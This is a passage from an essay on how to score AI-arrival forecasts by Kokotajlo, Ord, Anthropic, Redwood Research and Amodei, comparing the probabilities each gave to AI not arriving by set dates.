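If AI that matches top experts hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the year Kokotajlo considered most likely in early 2026 will have passed. He gave that outcome a 73% chance, so his forecast would hardly have failed. Ord's distribution gives roughly a 90% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by about then. If the two milestones are treated as the same, someone who had trusted both men equally would then trust Ord slightly more, by 55 to 45. A forecaster who had been 90% sure of arrival by the end of 2028 would lose far more credibility, because Kokotajlo would have given the actual outcome more than seven times as much probability.

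The *AI 2027* forecast for the superhuman coder faces a similar test at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo originally gave nearly a 50% chance that it would arrive by then. If it doesn't, a sceptic who had said 5% will have given that outcome almost twice the probability Kokotajlo did, a real but modest advantage.

Such comparisons need a probability and a clear definition. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic with making a dated prediction, but says a more precise one, with predictions for the steps before it, would have been better. The post supplies its own definition of powerful AI and gives it about a 6% chance by early 2027. If no such AI arrives by then, Redwood Research will have given that outcome about three times as much probability as Anthropic did if Anthropic's prediction meant 70%, but only 1.3 times as much if it meant 30%.

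The date by which a forecaster is almost certain AI will arrive can be a stricter test of the forecast than the most likely year. In February 2025 Amodei wrote that AI equal to a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, he gave only a 5% chance that it would not arrive by the end of 2030.

If advanced AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, that alone would move the median of Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast from December 2030 to about January 2033. Newspapers could report the change as a two-year delay, although it follows from the forecast he had already published.
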